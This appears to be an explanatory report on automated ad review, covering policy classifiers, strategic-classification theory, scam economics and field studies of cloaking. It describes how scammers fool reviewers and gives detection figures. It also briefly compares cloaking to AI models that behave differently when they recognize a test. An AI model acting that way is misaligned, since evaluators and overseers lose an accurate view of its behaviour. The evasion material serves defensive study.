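# What Automated Ad Review Reveals About Adversaries Who Evade Policy Classifiers

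## How online ads are reviewed and who tries to get past review

Online platforms such as Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sell advertising space to almost anyone with an account and a way to pay. The platform checks each ad against written policies before it runs and again while it is running. These policies ban some things, such as scams, counterfeit goods and malicious software, and restrict others, such as alcohol and gambling. This process, called ad review, also covers the advertiser and the landing page, which is the web page people reach by clicking the ad. Software makes most of the decisions because no workforce could read every ad. The main tool is the policy classifier, a model that predicts whether an item breaks a policy.

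According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads that year, but that total doesn't measure how many got through. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives a rough idea. Investigators concluded that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions (single showings of an ad) in the European Union. The finding, dated December 3, 2026, is preliminary, and Meta "firmly" rejected it, according to the Associated Press report in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

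### From the account to the auction

Suppose an advertiser wants to run a short video in which a well-known economist appears to recommend a trading app, with a link to a sign-up page. The advertiser first needs an account. Opening one on Meta takes little more than a name and a birthdate, according to Horwitz's (2025) Reuters report on a cache of the company's internal documents. Some platforms and countries also require advertiser verification, a check of the advertiser's legal identity before the platform accepts its ads. At this point the platform has registration details but no ad to review. Without verification, it doesn't know who the advertiser is, and even a valid identity document doesn't show what that person plans to sell.

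Criminals steal accounts with long, clean histories because they look safer. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes abusive accounts, where the rightful owner runs forbidden ads, from compromised ones, where a third party has taken over and runs unauthorized ads. The ads may look the same in both cases, so reviewers have to use other evidence, such as a sudden change in who creates the ads. They need to tell the cases apart because an abusive owner should be penalized, while the owner of a hijacked account should get it back.

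Next the advertiser submits the creative (the ad's text, image or video) and the landing page's address. Google's *About the ad review process* lists the headline, description, keywords, destination, images and video as subject to review, and Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* also includes the advertiser's targeting choices. To check the landing page, the platform sends a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. The crawler gets only what the server sends it at that moment. The server may send other visitors a different page, and the page may change an hour later. The crawler also can't follow a victim into a private chat, where much of an investment scam takes place.

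The fullest public account of what happens next is fairly old. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) described Google's whole system at the time. Many models scored each ad, using its wording, odd spellings that might be attempts at evasion, the landing page's layout, links and redirects, and the account's behaviour. The system combined these scores, and if the result was a confident "block" or "allow", it took effect without human review. Otherwise the ad might go to a trained expert. Google had tried cheaper crowd workers in pilot experiments but found their labels too poor for production use. Experts could also write rules by hand, which accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact but let Google respond to a new kind of attack within minutes.

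Ad review is still tiered, with a language model now in the middle. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google checks images. Policy experts, with help from a large language model, write short descriptions of things a policy forbids and of similar things it allows. Software converts the descriptions and images into points in a shared mathematical space, where points closer together are more similar in meaning. If an image matches more forbidden descriptions than permitted ones by a set margin, the system marks it as a violation. If it matches more permitted ones by that margin, it passes. Unclear images go to a language model tuned for the task, then to a person if that model's confidence is also low. The system then applies any violation verdict to similar-looking images.

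This works for tobacco, the example in the paper, because a cigarette is visible. It would work less well for the trading ad, because the video shows the economist's face but not whether the economist agreed to appear. A human reviewer can look for evidence of consent, and according to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, cases that depend on context go to trained staff. Their decisions then become training data, so the classifier can learn mistakes that reviewers make consistently.

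When an ad passes review at Google, its status changes to "Eligible" and it can start to run. Most Google reviews finish within one business day, and Meta gives 24 hours as typical, but when Horwitz submitted test ads promising implausible returns, Meta began approving them within 20 minutes. An approved ad then competes in an auction for each chance to be shown to a user. Review can still matter at this stage because Meta's systems estimate, before bidding starts, how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. Meta has used that estimate to set prices as well as to ban advertisers.

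### Re-checks, strikes and appeals

Meta reserves the right to review an approved ad again at any time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Under Re-Review Label Status* (September 2026) reported a Google label, "Under Re-Review", on an ad that was still running to a limited audience. A later review can draw on evidence that the first one lacked, such as complaints. Users who report an ad have often seen the landing page that the scammer shows to victims, so their reports are valuable against anyone who deceives the crawler. But users can report an ad only after they see it, and someone who has put money into a fake trading app may not report it for weeks because they believe the investment is doing well.

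Platforms also look for violations in ads that are already published. *RAVEN* (2025), a paper on a system for reviewing video ads, describes how reviewers routinely examine random samples of these ads, partly to catch what the model missed and partly to spot new types of violation. Random selection matters because reviewers who examined only the ads the classifier flagged would never learn about the forbidden ads it scores as safe.

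Once the platform finds a violation, it can reject the ad, penalize the account, or both. Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations* describes escalating penalties, starting with a warning for the first violation. If the advertiser keeps breaking the same policy, a first strike stops all its ads for three days. A second strike within 90 days stops them for seven days, and a third within 90 days of the second leads to account suspension. These penalties apply only to listed policies, including those on guns, tobacco, clickbait and personal loans. For violations it considers egregious, Google suspends the account immediately and without warning, and the suspension is permanent unless an appeal succeeds.

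Advertisers have at least six months to appeal a suspension at Google. Some must first prove their identity, and they lose the right to appeal after three failed attempts. Meta has relied "more heavily on teams of human reviewers" for appeals than for first reviews, according to company comments quoted by Social Media Today. On appeal, the reviewer also has the advertiser's explanation, which wasn't available at earlier stages. The rejection notice names the policy behind the decision, which honest shops need to know to fix their ads but scammers can use to work out what to change.

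An advertiser whose account is suspended may open another. Google's *Circumventing systems* policy forbids this, but to enforce it, Google must recognize the new account holder as the advertiser it banned. That depends on how much it knew about the advertiser before the ban.

### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a permitted ad or advertiser that the platform rejects or suspends, and a false negative is a forbidden one that it lets through. The table uses invented counts for 100,000 submitted ads, of which 1,000 break policy, so the prevalence of violations (their share of all ads) is 1%. The classifier estimates each ad's probability of breaking policy, and the platform rejects every ad whose probability is above a chosen level, the enforcement threshold.

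| | Threshold 95% | Threshold 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden ads rejected | 480 | 800 |
| Forbidden ads let through (false negatives) | 520 | 200 |
| Permitted ads rejected (false positives) | 20 | 300 |
| Permitted ads let through | 98,980 | 98,700 |
| Precision | 96% | 73% |
| Recall | 48% | 80% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, which is 480 out of 500 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of all violations that the classifier flags, which is 480 out of 1,000 at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 50% catches another 320 forbidden ads but wrongly rejects another 280 permitted ones. Choosing between the thresholds requires a human judgment about how much harm a scam ad does compared with a wrongful rejection. Overall accuracy doesn't help with that choice, because a system that approved every ad would be right 99% of the time.

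Prevalence can also mean the share of ad views, which can differ a lot from the share of ads. At the 95% threshold, forbidden ads make up about 0.5% of the ads that run. If each gets ten times the views of an average permitted ad, they account for about 5% of ad views.

A 95% threshold can be read as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, so that roughly 95 of every 100 ads scored at 95% violate policy. Sculley and colleagues recalibrated each model automatically because the meaning of raw scores drifted as Google retrained the models.

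Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires counting the violations nobody flagged. Luo and colleagues report 90.8% precision on tobacco images, compared with 89.1% for an older model. They report only relative recall, which pools the violations found by any of the compared models and measures the share each model caught. On that measure, their model scored 63.4% and the older one 48.2%. The pool leaves out images that every model missed, so true recall can't be higher than these figures and may be much lower. Google's 2011 system came closer to measuring true recall by sending experts some ads from every band of predicted risk, including apparently safe ones, and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

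All of these measures also assume that someone's verdict is correct. Palma and colleagues compared the verdicts of trained outside reviewers with those of subject experts on 397 unusually hard cases of suspected account hijacking. The reviewers' precision was 0.51 and their recall was 0.52. These figures don't describe ordinary ad review, but they suggest that sending the hardest cases to a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

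### Who tries to get past review

Operators of investment scams use ads to start conversations. In a case Horwitz recounts, ads on Facebook and Instagram led people into WhatsApp groups, where supposed American advisers steered them into buying stock at vastly inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds. A single victim can lose tens of thousands of dollars, and finding one costs very little. Horwitz's own test ads, on a planned budget of about $300, drew more than three dozen inquiries in four days, or at most about $8 each. An ad can therefore be profitable even if it runs for only a few hours. After the platform removes it, the scammer still has the contact details of everyone who replied, and the rest of the fraud happens where the platform's ad reviewers can't see it.

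Sellers of banned goods and services operate more like ordinary retailers. They advertise unlicensed casinos, prohibited medical products, weapons or counterfeit fashion, and they earn a margin on each order or keep what gamblers lose. An ad that runs only briefly can be profitable, since removing it doesn't cancel the orders already placed, and gamblers who have signed up can return without seeing another ad. But these sellers want a steady flow of new customers, so they have good reason to hold many accounts and shift their ads between them. In May 2025, Meta staff predicted that closing a batch of Chinese accounts would not reduce banned ads for long. One company in Shenzhen advertised for staff with experience of distributing "small black goods", slang for black-market products, in Europe and America.

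Malware distributors need the victim to download something or type a password into a fake page. They then make money by emptying bank accounts, demanding ransoms, or selling stolen passwords and access to infected machines. Even if the platform takes the ad down within hours, anyone who has already installed the fake program is still infected. Distributors can also use stolen passwords to get into advertising accounts and run their next ads under a reputable business's name.

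A service trade supplies these groups and makes money whether or not any particular fraud succeeds. Account sellers supply new, fake or stolen accounts. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its advertising business in China, found that buying one was "trivially easy". Agencies rent out accounts that receive special treatment, for a sign-up fee and a cut of the advertising budget; the three resellers that Horwitz approached asked for $30 or less. When Meta's software flags an ad from one of these accounts, the ad stays up until a person has reviewed it, which may take days. Meta staff wrote that this delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions."

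Cloaking vendors sell software that disguises a forbidden ad as a harmless one. The Propellerfish consultants also found people using AI tools to forge documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. Because these trades exist, a newcomer needs money more than skill to get past review, and a vendor with hundreds of customers can learn from all of their rejections.

Cloaking, malvertising and deepfake endorsements are easy to confuse. Cloaking deceives reviewers by showing them a harmless page while intended victims see a different one at the same address. Meta's *circumventing systems* rule prohibits it regardless of what the hidden page sells. Malvertising means ads that lead to malicious software or to pages that steal login details. The term refers to what happens to the person who clicks, so an ad can be malvertising even if its operator doesn't try to hide the page from reviewers.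 A deepfake endorsement is an ad in which AI-made or altered media shows a real person recommending something they never recommended. The deception is in the ad itself, where both the reviewer and the user can see it. The trading ad from earlier would be a deepfake endorsement, and its operator might well use cloaking too.

### Why ad review is informative about evasion

In most research on fooling classifiers, and in most tests of AI monitors (AI systems that check the outputs or actions of other AI systems), researchers play the attacker. A researcher has limited time, often knows how the defence works, and can stop once there is a result to publish. Ad review faces real attackers who are paid by results. They lose an account and some advertising money when a trick fails, so a trick that many of them keep using probably works against some platform at least some of the time. There are enough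 of them to try many approaches at once, and they come back after a ban and share what they learn. In April 2025 Meta staff studied online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google.

The record of evasion is uneven, however, because investigators can describe a method only after someone has noticed it through a complaint, a random sample, a leak or an arrest. It leaves out methods that nobody has caught yet, which may be the most effective.

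## Theory: what happens when the people being classified adapt

A classifier learns from past examples and works well as long as new ones resemble them. Advertisers rewrite their ads after a rejection, so new ads may no longer resemble those examples. An adaptive adversary is someone who observes a classifier's decisions and changes behaviour in response. Computer scientists model the contest as a game, specifying who moves when, what each side knows and how much each side values each outcome.

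### Two versions of the game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats email spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier first trains a spam filter as if nobody will try to fool it. Adversary then alters the spam and leaves legitimate mail alone, and Classifier adjusts the filter to account for the alterations. Every alteration has a cost, and Adversary makes it only if a delivered message is worth more. For example, a spammer could get any message through by deleting the sales pitch, but the message would then sell nothing.

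The filter gives each word a score for how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores, and blocks messages whose total is above a cutoff. The spammer looks for the easiest changes that bring the total below the cutoff. The filter responds by calculating how likely it is that a spammer produced an innocent-looking message by disguising a worse one, and counts that likelihood as evidence of spam.

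In one test with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94. When the spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, that filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the spammer swapped words for synonyms, missing 164 messages while the ordinary filter missed 408. These results depend on the filter having an exact model of how the spammer chooses changes. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never settled. Words that spammers used as camouflage began to look suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

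*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game in which the person being classified moves last. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier and must then use it. The other, Contestant, reads it and decides whether changing their attributes is worth it. The paper's example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, since that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. Jury aims to accept the contestants who deserved it before they changed anything, and to reject the rest.

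"Strategic Classification" gives an efficient, near-optimal method for cases where each state has a price, as a collection of books does, and moving to a higher-priced state costs the difference. The method is to raise the bar by the amount people will pay to reach it. Suppose a platform wants to accept advertisers with more than $100 worth of genuine trading history, and approval is worth $200 to everyone. Anyone less than $200 short of the bar will buy the missing history, so the platform should set the bar at $300. Advertisers who start above $100 will then buy whatever history they lack, and the others won't.

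Every decision in this example is correct, but honest advertisers have spent up to $200 each on history they didn't need, and Jury's score doesn't include that expense. The method also depends on approval being worth the same to everyone. If approval is worth $1,000 to a scammer and $200 to a small shop, a threshold high enough to stop the scammer will also stop the shop.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. These worst-case results rule out a fast general method, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, but they don't show that any particular platform's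 problem is hard.

### Where ad review differs

Both games assume that the person being classified knows the classifier, but ad platforms publish their policies and keep their classifiers private. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an adversary could learn enough about a hidden classifier to beat it. They found efficient ways to do this for classifiers that add up weighted scores. Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. Advertisers see one of these decisions each time an ad is approved or rejected, so secrecy delays evasion for a time that depends on how many ads they can submit before losing access.

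A platform could also make its decisions less predictable. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that choosing at random among several classifiers sometimes beats the best single one and never does worse, provided the platform picks the best mixture. People can't tell which classifier to prepare for. But an advertiser who can resubmit the same ad may keep trying until a lenient classifier approves it.

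*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) points out that most of this theory covers either a single attempt or repeated dealings with one unchanging classifier. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who move up or down a series of classifiers, each harder to pass and more rewarding than the last. A well-designed series can make honesty the better choice even when cheating takes less effort at each step, because past actions affect future prospects. Strikes against an account similarly give an advertiser who wants to keep it a reason to follow the rules, but they do little to deter someone who plans to abandon the account within days.

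The costs of cheating also change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models how the current classifier affects the future cost of cheating. In advertising, a platform that trusts old accounts creates a market for them, and as that market grows, they may become easier to buy.

Platforms also have defences besides the classifier, such as the audits and penalties modelled in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026). In the paper's example, an applicant can qualify honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a document at a cost of 0.2, with a further penalty of 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs an average of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, faking costs an average of 1.0, so the applicant qualifies honestly.

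Only the product of detection and penalty matters to the applicant, so in principle harsher penalties could make up for weak detection. This is difficult with scammers because the platform's own harshest penalty is usually a ban, which may cost a scammer little more than the price of another account but could ruin an honest business. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the opposite.

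Google's engineers knew about the early game models but treated evasion as an operational problem. Sculley and colleagues wrote in 2011 that accurately modelling motivated adversaries was "problematic in real-world settings". The engineers retrained models often, automatically removed handwritten rules that had stopped working, and kept human experts involved partly because this made the system harder to reverse-engineer. They also saved a snapshot of an ad's features when an expert labelled it, since the ad might change later. These methods don't require knowing what a scammer earns or pays, but they also can't show whether fraud has become unprofitable. The following calculations begin to address that question.

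### A hundred attempts

Suppose a policy classifier catches 99% of forbidden ads and a scammer submits 100 variants of one ad. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the scammer has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 299 variants, the chance is 95%. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% cuts the chance for 100 variants to about 10%, but a scammer who can produce 1,000 again has a 63% chance.

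Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, especially since advertisers submit many similar ads to Google. If the classifier gives all 100 variants the same verdict, the chance of success stays at 1%. If the variants fall into ten groups and every ad in a group gets the same verdict, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. So the scammer wants variants that look different to the classifier but sell the same thing. Correlation can also help the scammer, because once one variant passes, close copies will probably pass too.

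Scammers may also learn from rejections. If the chance of passing rises from 1% to 5% per attempt after the first 20 of 100 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%, compared with 63% if the chance per attempt stays at 1%.

Suppose the platform bans an account after three rejections. A scammer who can't come back has only three attempts and about a 3% chance of getting an ad through. If the scammer can buy more accounts, the ban only makes attempts more expensive. Getting one ad through takes about 34 accounts on average, which cost roughly $1,000 at $30 each, the most that resellers quoted to Horwitz. If the platform also recognizes and refuses half of the new accounts, the price doubles.

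In practice, a banned scammer can lose more than the account. DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues analysed two years of internal data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud* (2017). Bing blacklisted web domains used for fraud and could also blacklist payment methods, so a scammer might have to replace them after each ban. Fraudulent advertisers also created less than a tenth as many ads as honest ones. The researchers' explanation is that every extra ad gives Bing another way to identify the advertiser, which would give scammers on Bing a reason to limit their attempts.

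### Why half the flags can be wrong

In the earlier example of 100,000 ads at 1% prevalence, a classifier with 99% recall catches 990 of the 1,000 forbidden ads. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 permitted ads, that adds another 990 flags, so half of its flags are wrong even though it misjudges only 1% of each kind of ad. With the same error rates, if only 100 of the ads break policy, about 91% of flags are wrong.

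The result depends heavily on what the platform is judging. DeBlasio and colleagues found that more than a third of new Bing advertiser accounts, and more than half near the end of their study, later turned out to be fraudulent. If half the accounts are fraudulent, about 99% of the flags from a classifier with the same error rates are correct. That makes sign-up a good place to act, but precision doesn't measure the risk to honest newcomers, who still have a 1% chance of being wrongly refused.

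To reach 95% precision at 1% prevalence without losing recall, the platform would have to cut wrongful flags to about one permitted ad in 1,900. It could also run flagged ads through a second classifier. If that classifier has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 980 of the forbidden ads and only about 10 of the permitted ones. Sculley and colleagues used a related design for difficult categories, in which a coarse model cleared the obviously good ads and specialized models examined the rest. The gain is smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag an honest debt-advice ad that resembles a loan scam.

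### What a threshold says about costs

Suppose a classifier gives an advertiser a probability p of being a violator. Let C_FP be the cost of banning an honest advertiser and C_FN the cost of leaving a violator alone. A ban has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The ban is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Dalvi and colleagues use the same rule with extra terms for the value of correct decisions. At a threshold of 95%, C_FP must be 19 times C_FN. A company that bans advertisers only above 95%, as Meta has done, is acting as if one wrongful ban were as bad as 19 missed violators, whether or not anyone there chose that ratio. The ratio is 1 to 1 at a threshold of 50% and 99 to 1 at 99%.

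In Dalvi and colleagues' spam test, making the ordinary filter more cautious about blocking legitimate email let more spam through. When they raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate email from 10 times the penalty for missing spam to 1,000 times, the filter blocked one legitimate message instead of two, but missed 165 spam messages instead of 94. These results are for mail that nobody had tampered with.

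The formula can count the platform's losses alone or include the victims' losses too. A missed scam costs its victims money while the platform collects revenue from the ad. For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a report commissioned by the British regulator Ofcom, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who had worked on platform safety. They noted that most businesses pay a fee when a customer disputes a purchase, but a platform pays nothing when a customer disputes something bought through one of its ads. A platform that counts only its own losses will tend to choose a higher threshold than one that also counts the victims' losses.

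The formula also allows only two actions, banning an advertiser or allowing it. A platform can also send the case to a human reviewer, or charge suspicious advertisers more, as Meta has done with penalty bids. Suppose a missed violator counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful ban as 19, and a perfectly reliable human review as 0.2. Review then has the lowest expected loss for any advertiser whose probability of being a violator is between 20% and about 99%. Reviewers' mistakes narrow that range, and the outside reviewers whom Palma and colleagues tested on hard cases made many. Still, this helps explain why Sculley and colleagues said they could not trade false positives off against false negatives. Both were so harmful at Google that paying experts to settle uncertain cases made more sense.

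Adaptation can also make the probabilities wrong. If violators learn to keep their scores just below 95%, the share of violators among advertisers in that range will be higher than the scores, at least until the platform recalibrates the model.

### When a scam campaign makes money

Gurley and Allen describe the goal of fraud prevention as making fraud "not worth the effort". A simple formula for that is:

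profit = earnings per hour × survival time − account and set-up costs.

The break-even survival time is the account and set-up costs divided by hourly earnings after paying for the ads. If an account costs $30, the web page and other preparations cost $170, and the campaign earns $50 an hour after paying for the ads, it breaks even after four hours.

That assumes the scammer needs only one account. The next table keeps these invented prices and assumes each attempt has an independent 99% chance of being caught by the classifier.

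| What happens after a rejection | Accounts needed, on average | Cost before the ad runs | Break-even survival time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scammer can keep trying | 1 | $200 | 4 hours |
| Ban after three rejections | 34 | $1,180 | 24 hours |
| Ban after one rejection | 100 | $3,170 | 63 hours |

The same classifier can be a nuisance or a serious obstacle to evaders, depending on how much they lose when an ad is rejected. The platform's main options are to detect violations more accurately, detect them sooner, and make it more expensive for removed advertisers to return.

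If the classifier catches 99.5% of attempts instead of 99%, the break-even time under the three-rejection rule rises from 24 hours to 44. If the scammer can keep trying from one account, the break-even time stays at four hours, because the extra attempts require nothing but time.

A platform can make it more expensive for a banned scammer to return. Doubling the price of an account has almost the same effect as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds, and doing both raises the break-even time to about 84 hours. Gurley and Allen's interviewees suggested requiring things that are hard to replace and refusing prepaid cards and other disposable payment methods. One interviewee estimated that an identity check costs about a dollar, but the platform may lose more from honest advertisers who give up when asked for documents.

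Faster detection shortens a campaign without changing its break-even time. On Bing, most fraudulent accounts that posted ads lasted less than eight hours after their first ad, and 90% of shutdowns came within four days. At those speeds, many campaigns in the table would lose money. But DeBlasio and colleagues also found that the top 10% of fraudulent advertisers received more than 95% of the clicks on fraudulent ads, so the typical account is a poor guide to where fraudsters make their money.

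Suppose nine campaigns last eight hours each and a tenth lasts 30 days. The ten average 79 hours, which is long enough to make a profit even under the strictest rule in the table. Removing the nine short campaigns after four hours instead of eight lowers the average only to 76 hours, while removing the long one after four days lowers it to 17.

Time to removal can also be the wrong measure. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then disappear, so taking their ads down after four hours instead of eight achieves nothing. Gurley and Allen therefore recommend tracking how many views an ad gets before removal, as well as how long removal takes, and suggest making new accounts wait before they can reach a large audience. Sculley and colleagues likewise prioritized widely seen ads when choosing which ones experts should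 check.

### The missing numbers

Theory can show how these quantities interact, but not what their values are. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They gave each feature one of three cost values, which they called "rather arbitrary". Their method still beat a standard classifier when they made the assumed costs somewhat wrong. This suggests that rough costs can be good enough for choosing a classifier, but it doesn't make them good enough for estimating a break-even time, which changes in direct proportion to the costs.

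Platforms know some of the missing numbers, such as how long the accounts they catch survive, but even these are incomplete. DeBlasio and colleagues could count only the fraud that Bing eventually detected, and thought the true amount might be at least twice as high. The pass rate of forbidden ads is as hard to measure as recall, and platforms rarely know how much victims pay. Errors in these figures can change whether a scam appears profitable. If the campaign in the table earns $500 an hour instead of $50, its break-even time under the strictest rule falls from 63 hours to about six, so a scam that lasts eight hours makes money.

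## Field measurements of cloaking, malvertising and hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Researchers outside the platforms can estimate some of these missing numbers by visiting the pages behind ads. Their main obstacle is cloaking, because a site that shows a harmless page to a platform's crawler can show the same page to a researcher's. The results therefore depend on how well the researcher's crawler imitates an ordinary visitor.

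### The scammer's classifier

Cloaking software is a classifier, like the platform's review system. It decides, as each visitor arrives, whether that visitor is a reviewer or a possible victim. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten popular cloaking packages from sellers on underground forums and analysed their code. The packages' prices ranged from $167 to $13,188.

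The packages told customers from crawlers partly by the visitor's network, since a home connection suggests a customer and a search company's address suggests a crawler. They also checked browser traits, such as the browser's reported name and whether it can run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. They looked at behaviour too, because a real customer usually arrives through a search result or an ad and then clicks on something. Some packages treated anyone who came back within 24 hours as a crawler. The six most advanced packages had many of these checks in common, and the researchers thought sellers might be sharing or copying whatever works.

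Sellers and their customers also pool information about reviewers. Three packages used the same list of 54,166 addresses belonging to search engines and other crawlers. A subscription cost $350 a year, and the list was updated twice a day. Subscribers could send the service details of their own visitors to help it spot new crawlers. A fourth package came with a fixed list of more than 51 million addresses from 122 organizations, including 30 security companies and several universities. One of these was MIT, so genuine customers on its network would also have seen the harmless page.

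Scammers can get away with being this crude because admitting a reviewer costs them far more than turning away a customer. Suppose a lost customer costs $1 in expected profit, while an admitted reviewer costs $500 in lost accounts and business. By the threshold formula given earlier, the software should block anyone whose chance of being a reviewer is above 1/(1 + 500), or about 0.2%. Meta, by contrast, has banned advertisers only when it put the chance of fraud above 95%. The platform can exploit the scammer's caution by making its reviewers more like ordinary customers, which forces the scammer to turn away more real customers. AI models that behave differently when they recognize a test create a similar problem for their evaluators.

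A scammer can also get past review without sorting visitors, by submitting a harmless page and changing it after approval. Security researchers describe this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Invernizzi and colleagues mention it as a possible part of a cloaking strategy but didn't measure how often it happens. Some of their false alarms came from websites that had revised their content between visits. Because honest pages change too, finding that a page has changed proves little, and a platform that re-checks pages has to review the new version against its policies.

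Scammers can also disguise the ad itself, or redirect visitors to the scam after they reach the landing page. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against ad fraud, describes scammers who substitute harmless versions of both the creative and the landing page. In its example, someone who clicks an ad about a celebrity scandal reaches a generic news-style page that then redirects to a cryptocurrency scam. A crawler that stopped at the first page would miss the scam.

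### Comparing what two visitors see

To detect cloaking, researchers fetch the same address while posing as different kinds of visitors and compare the results. This is difficult because legitimate pages vary too. News sites update constantly, shops may show local prices, and many sites send phones a simpler layout.

Invernizzi and colleagues used 11 browser profiles. The simplest was a program that identified itself as Google's crawler, and the most realistic were full Chrome browsers that used home or mobile connections and clicked on the page as a person might. Each profile visited each address three times, for 33 visits per address. The system compared the pages' text, structure, images, screenshots, topics and redirects. It also measured how much a page changed between visits from the same profile. If a page differs as much between two visits by one profile as between visits by a crawler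 and a phone, the difference is probably due to ordinary updates.

The researchers trained and tested their classifier on 75,079 popular websites, which they presumed honest, and 19,867 counterfeit shops from an earlier study of cloaking. It classified 95.5% of sites correctly, in a sample that was nearly four-fifths popular sites. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites and missed 18% of the shops, although some of those shops had closed or turned out not to cloak.

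They then ran it on 20,506 Google ads for mobile users, chosen with keywords that scammers favour, such as the names of weight-loss supplements and popular apps. It flagged 4.9% of the ads as cloaked, compared with 11.7% of 115,071 search results for luxury goods. The researchers suggested that cloakers use ads less because ads cost money.

The classifier flagged 4.9% of the ads, or about 1,000. If its error rates on the labelled sample also held for these ads, about 175 of the flags were mistakes and it missed about 180 cloaked ads, so the corrected estimate is still about 4.9%. But the labelled cloakers were counterfeit shops found through search, and the classifier may have done better or worse on ads for diet pills. The 4.9% also isn't the prevalence of cloaking among all Google ads, because it depends on the choice of keywords. The researchers didn't track removals, so the study doesn't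 show how many of these ads Google eventually caught.

About 61% of the cloaked ads changed the page in place instead of redirecting the visitor, compared with 22% of the cloaked search results. Earlier detectors that looked only for different redirects would have missed most of these ads. Half of the cloaked ads checked whether the visitor's browser could run JavaScript, about a fifth checked for Google's network addresses or its crawler's name, and 18% waited for a click.

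*Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) moved the comparison into the user's browser. When someone clicks on a Google result or ad, a browser extension asks a server for a compact summary of what a crawler receives at that address and compares it with the page on the screen. The user's copy of the page never leaves their computer. The summaries use 64-bit fingerprints of the page's words and structure, designed so that similar pages have similar fingerprints. The server visits each page several times to measure how much it normally changes. This check is hard for cloakers to avoid because they have to show the scam to real customers to make money.

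The system caught 97.1% of the 1,195 cloaked pages in a labelled set of 6,503 pages from search results, and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the honest pages. Duan and colleagues then surveyed ads with automated browsers instead of real users. They found cloaking on seven of 2,219 pages advertised under spam-prone keywords (0.32%) and on 17 of 25,209 pages advertised under popular keywords (0.07%). Most of the cloaked ads sold illicit services. One ad that appeared in searches for "essay writing" led customers to a plagiarism service but showed crawlers a page about hotels.

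The rate for spam-prone keywords is about a fifteenth of what Invernizzi and colleagues found. Duan and colleagues' crawler used Google's crawler name but not Google's network addresses, so it could miss cloaking that depends on the address. This may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, since only about a fifth of the cloaked ads in the earlier study checked for Google by either address or name. The two teams also searched for different products, and Duan and colleagues confirmed each case by hand, while the earlier figure came directly from a classifier.

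Both studies used crawlers with a fixed set of browser profiles. *PhishParrot* (2025) describes a crawler that uses a language model to adapt its profile to each suspicious site. This helps when a scam targets a specific group, such as phone users in one country, because no fixed set can cover every audience. Models that compare an ad with its landing page are limited in the same way, because they can't find a mismatch if the crawler retrieves the harmless version of the page.

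### Cloaking as a service

Scammers no longer need to install or maintain this software. Varonis' *How Threat Actors Use AI to Hide Malicious Sites* (2025) describes online cloaking services, one of which costs as little as about $100 a month. Its seller claims to apply machine learning to more than 900 features of each visit. The campaign in the earlier break-even example earned $50 an hour, so it would have to survive two more hours to cover a month's subscription. A scammer running several campaigns could spread the cost over all of them.

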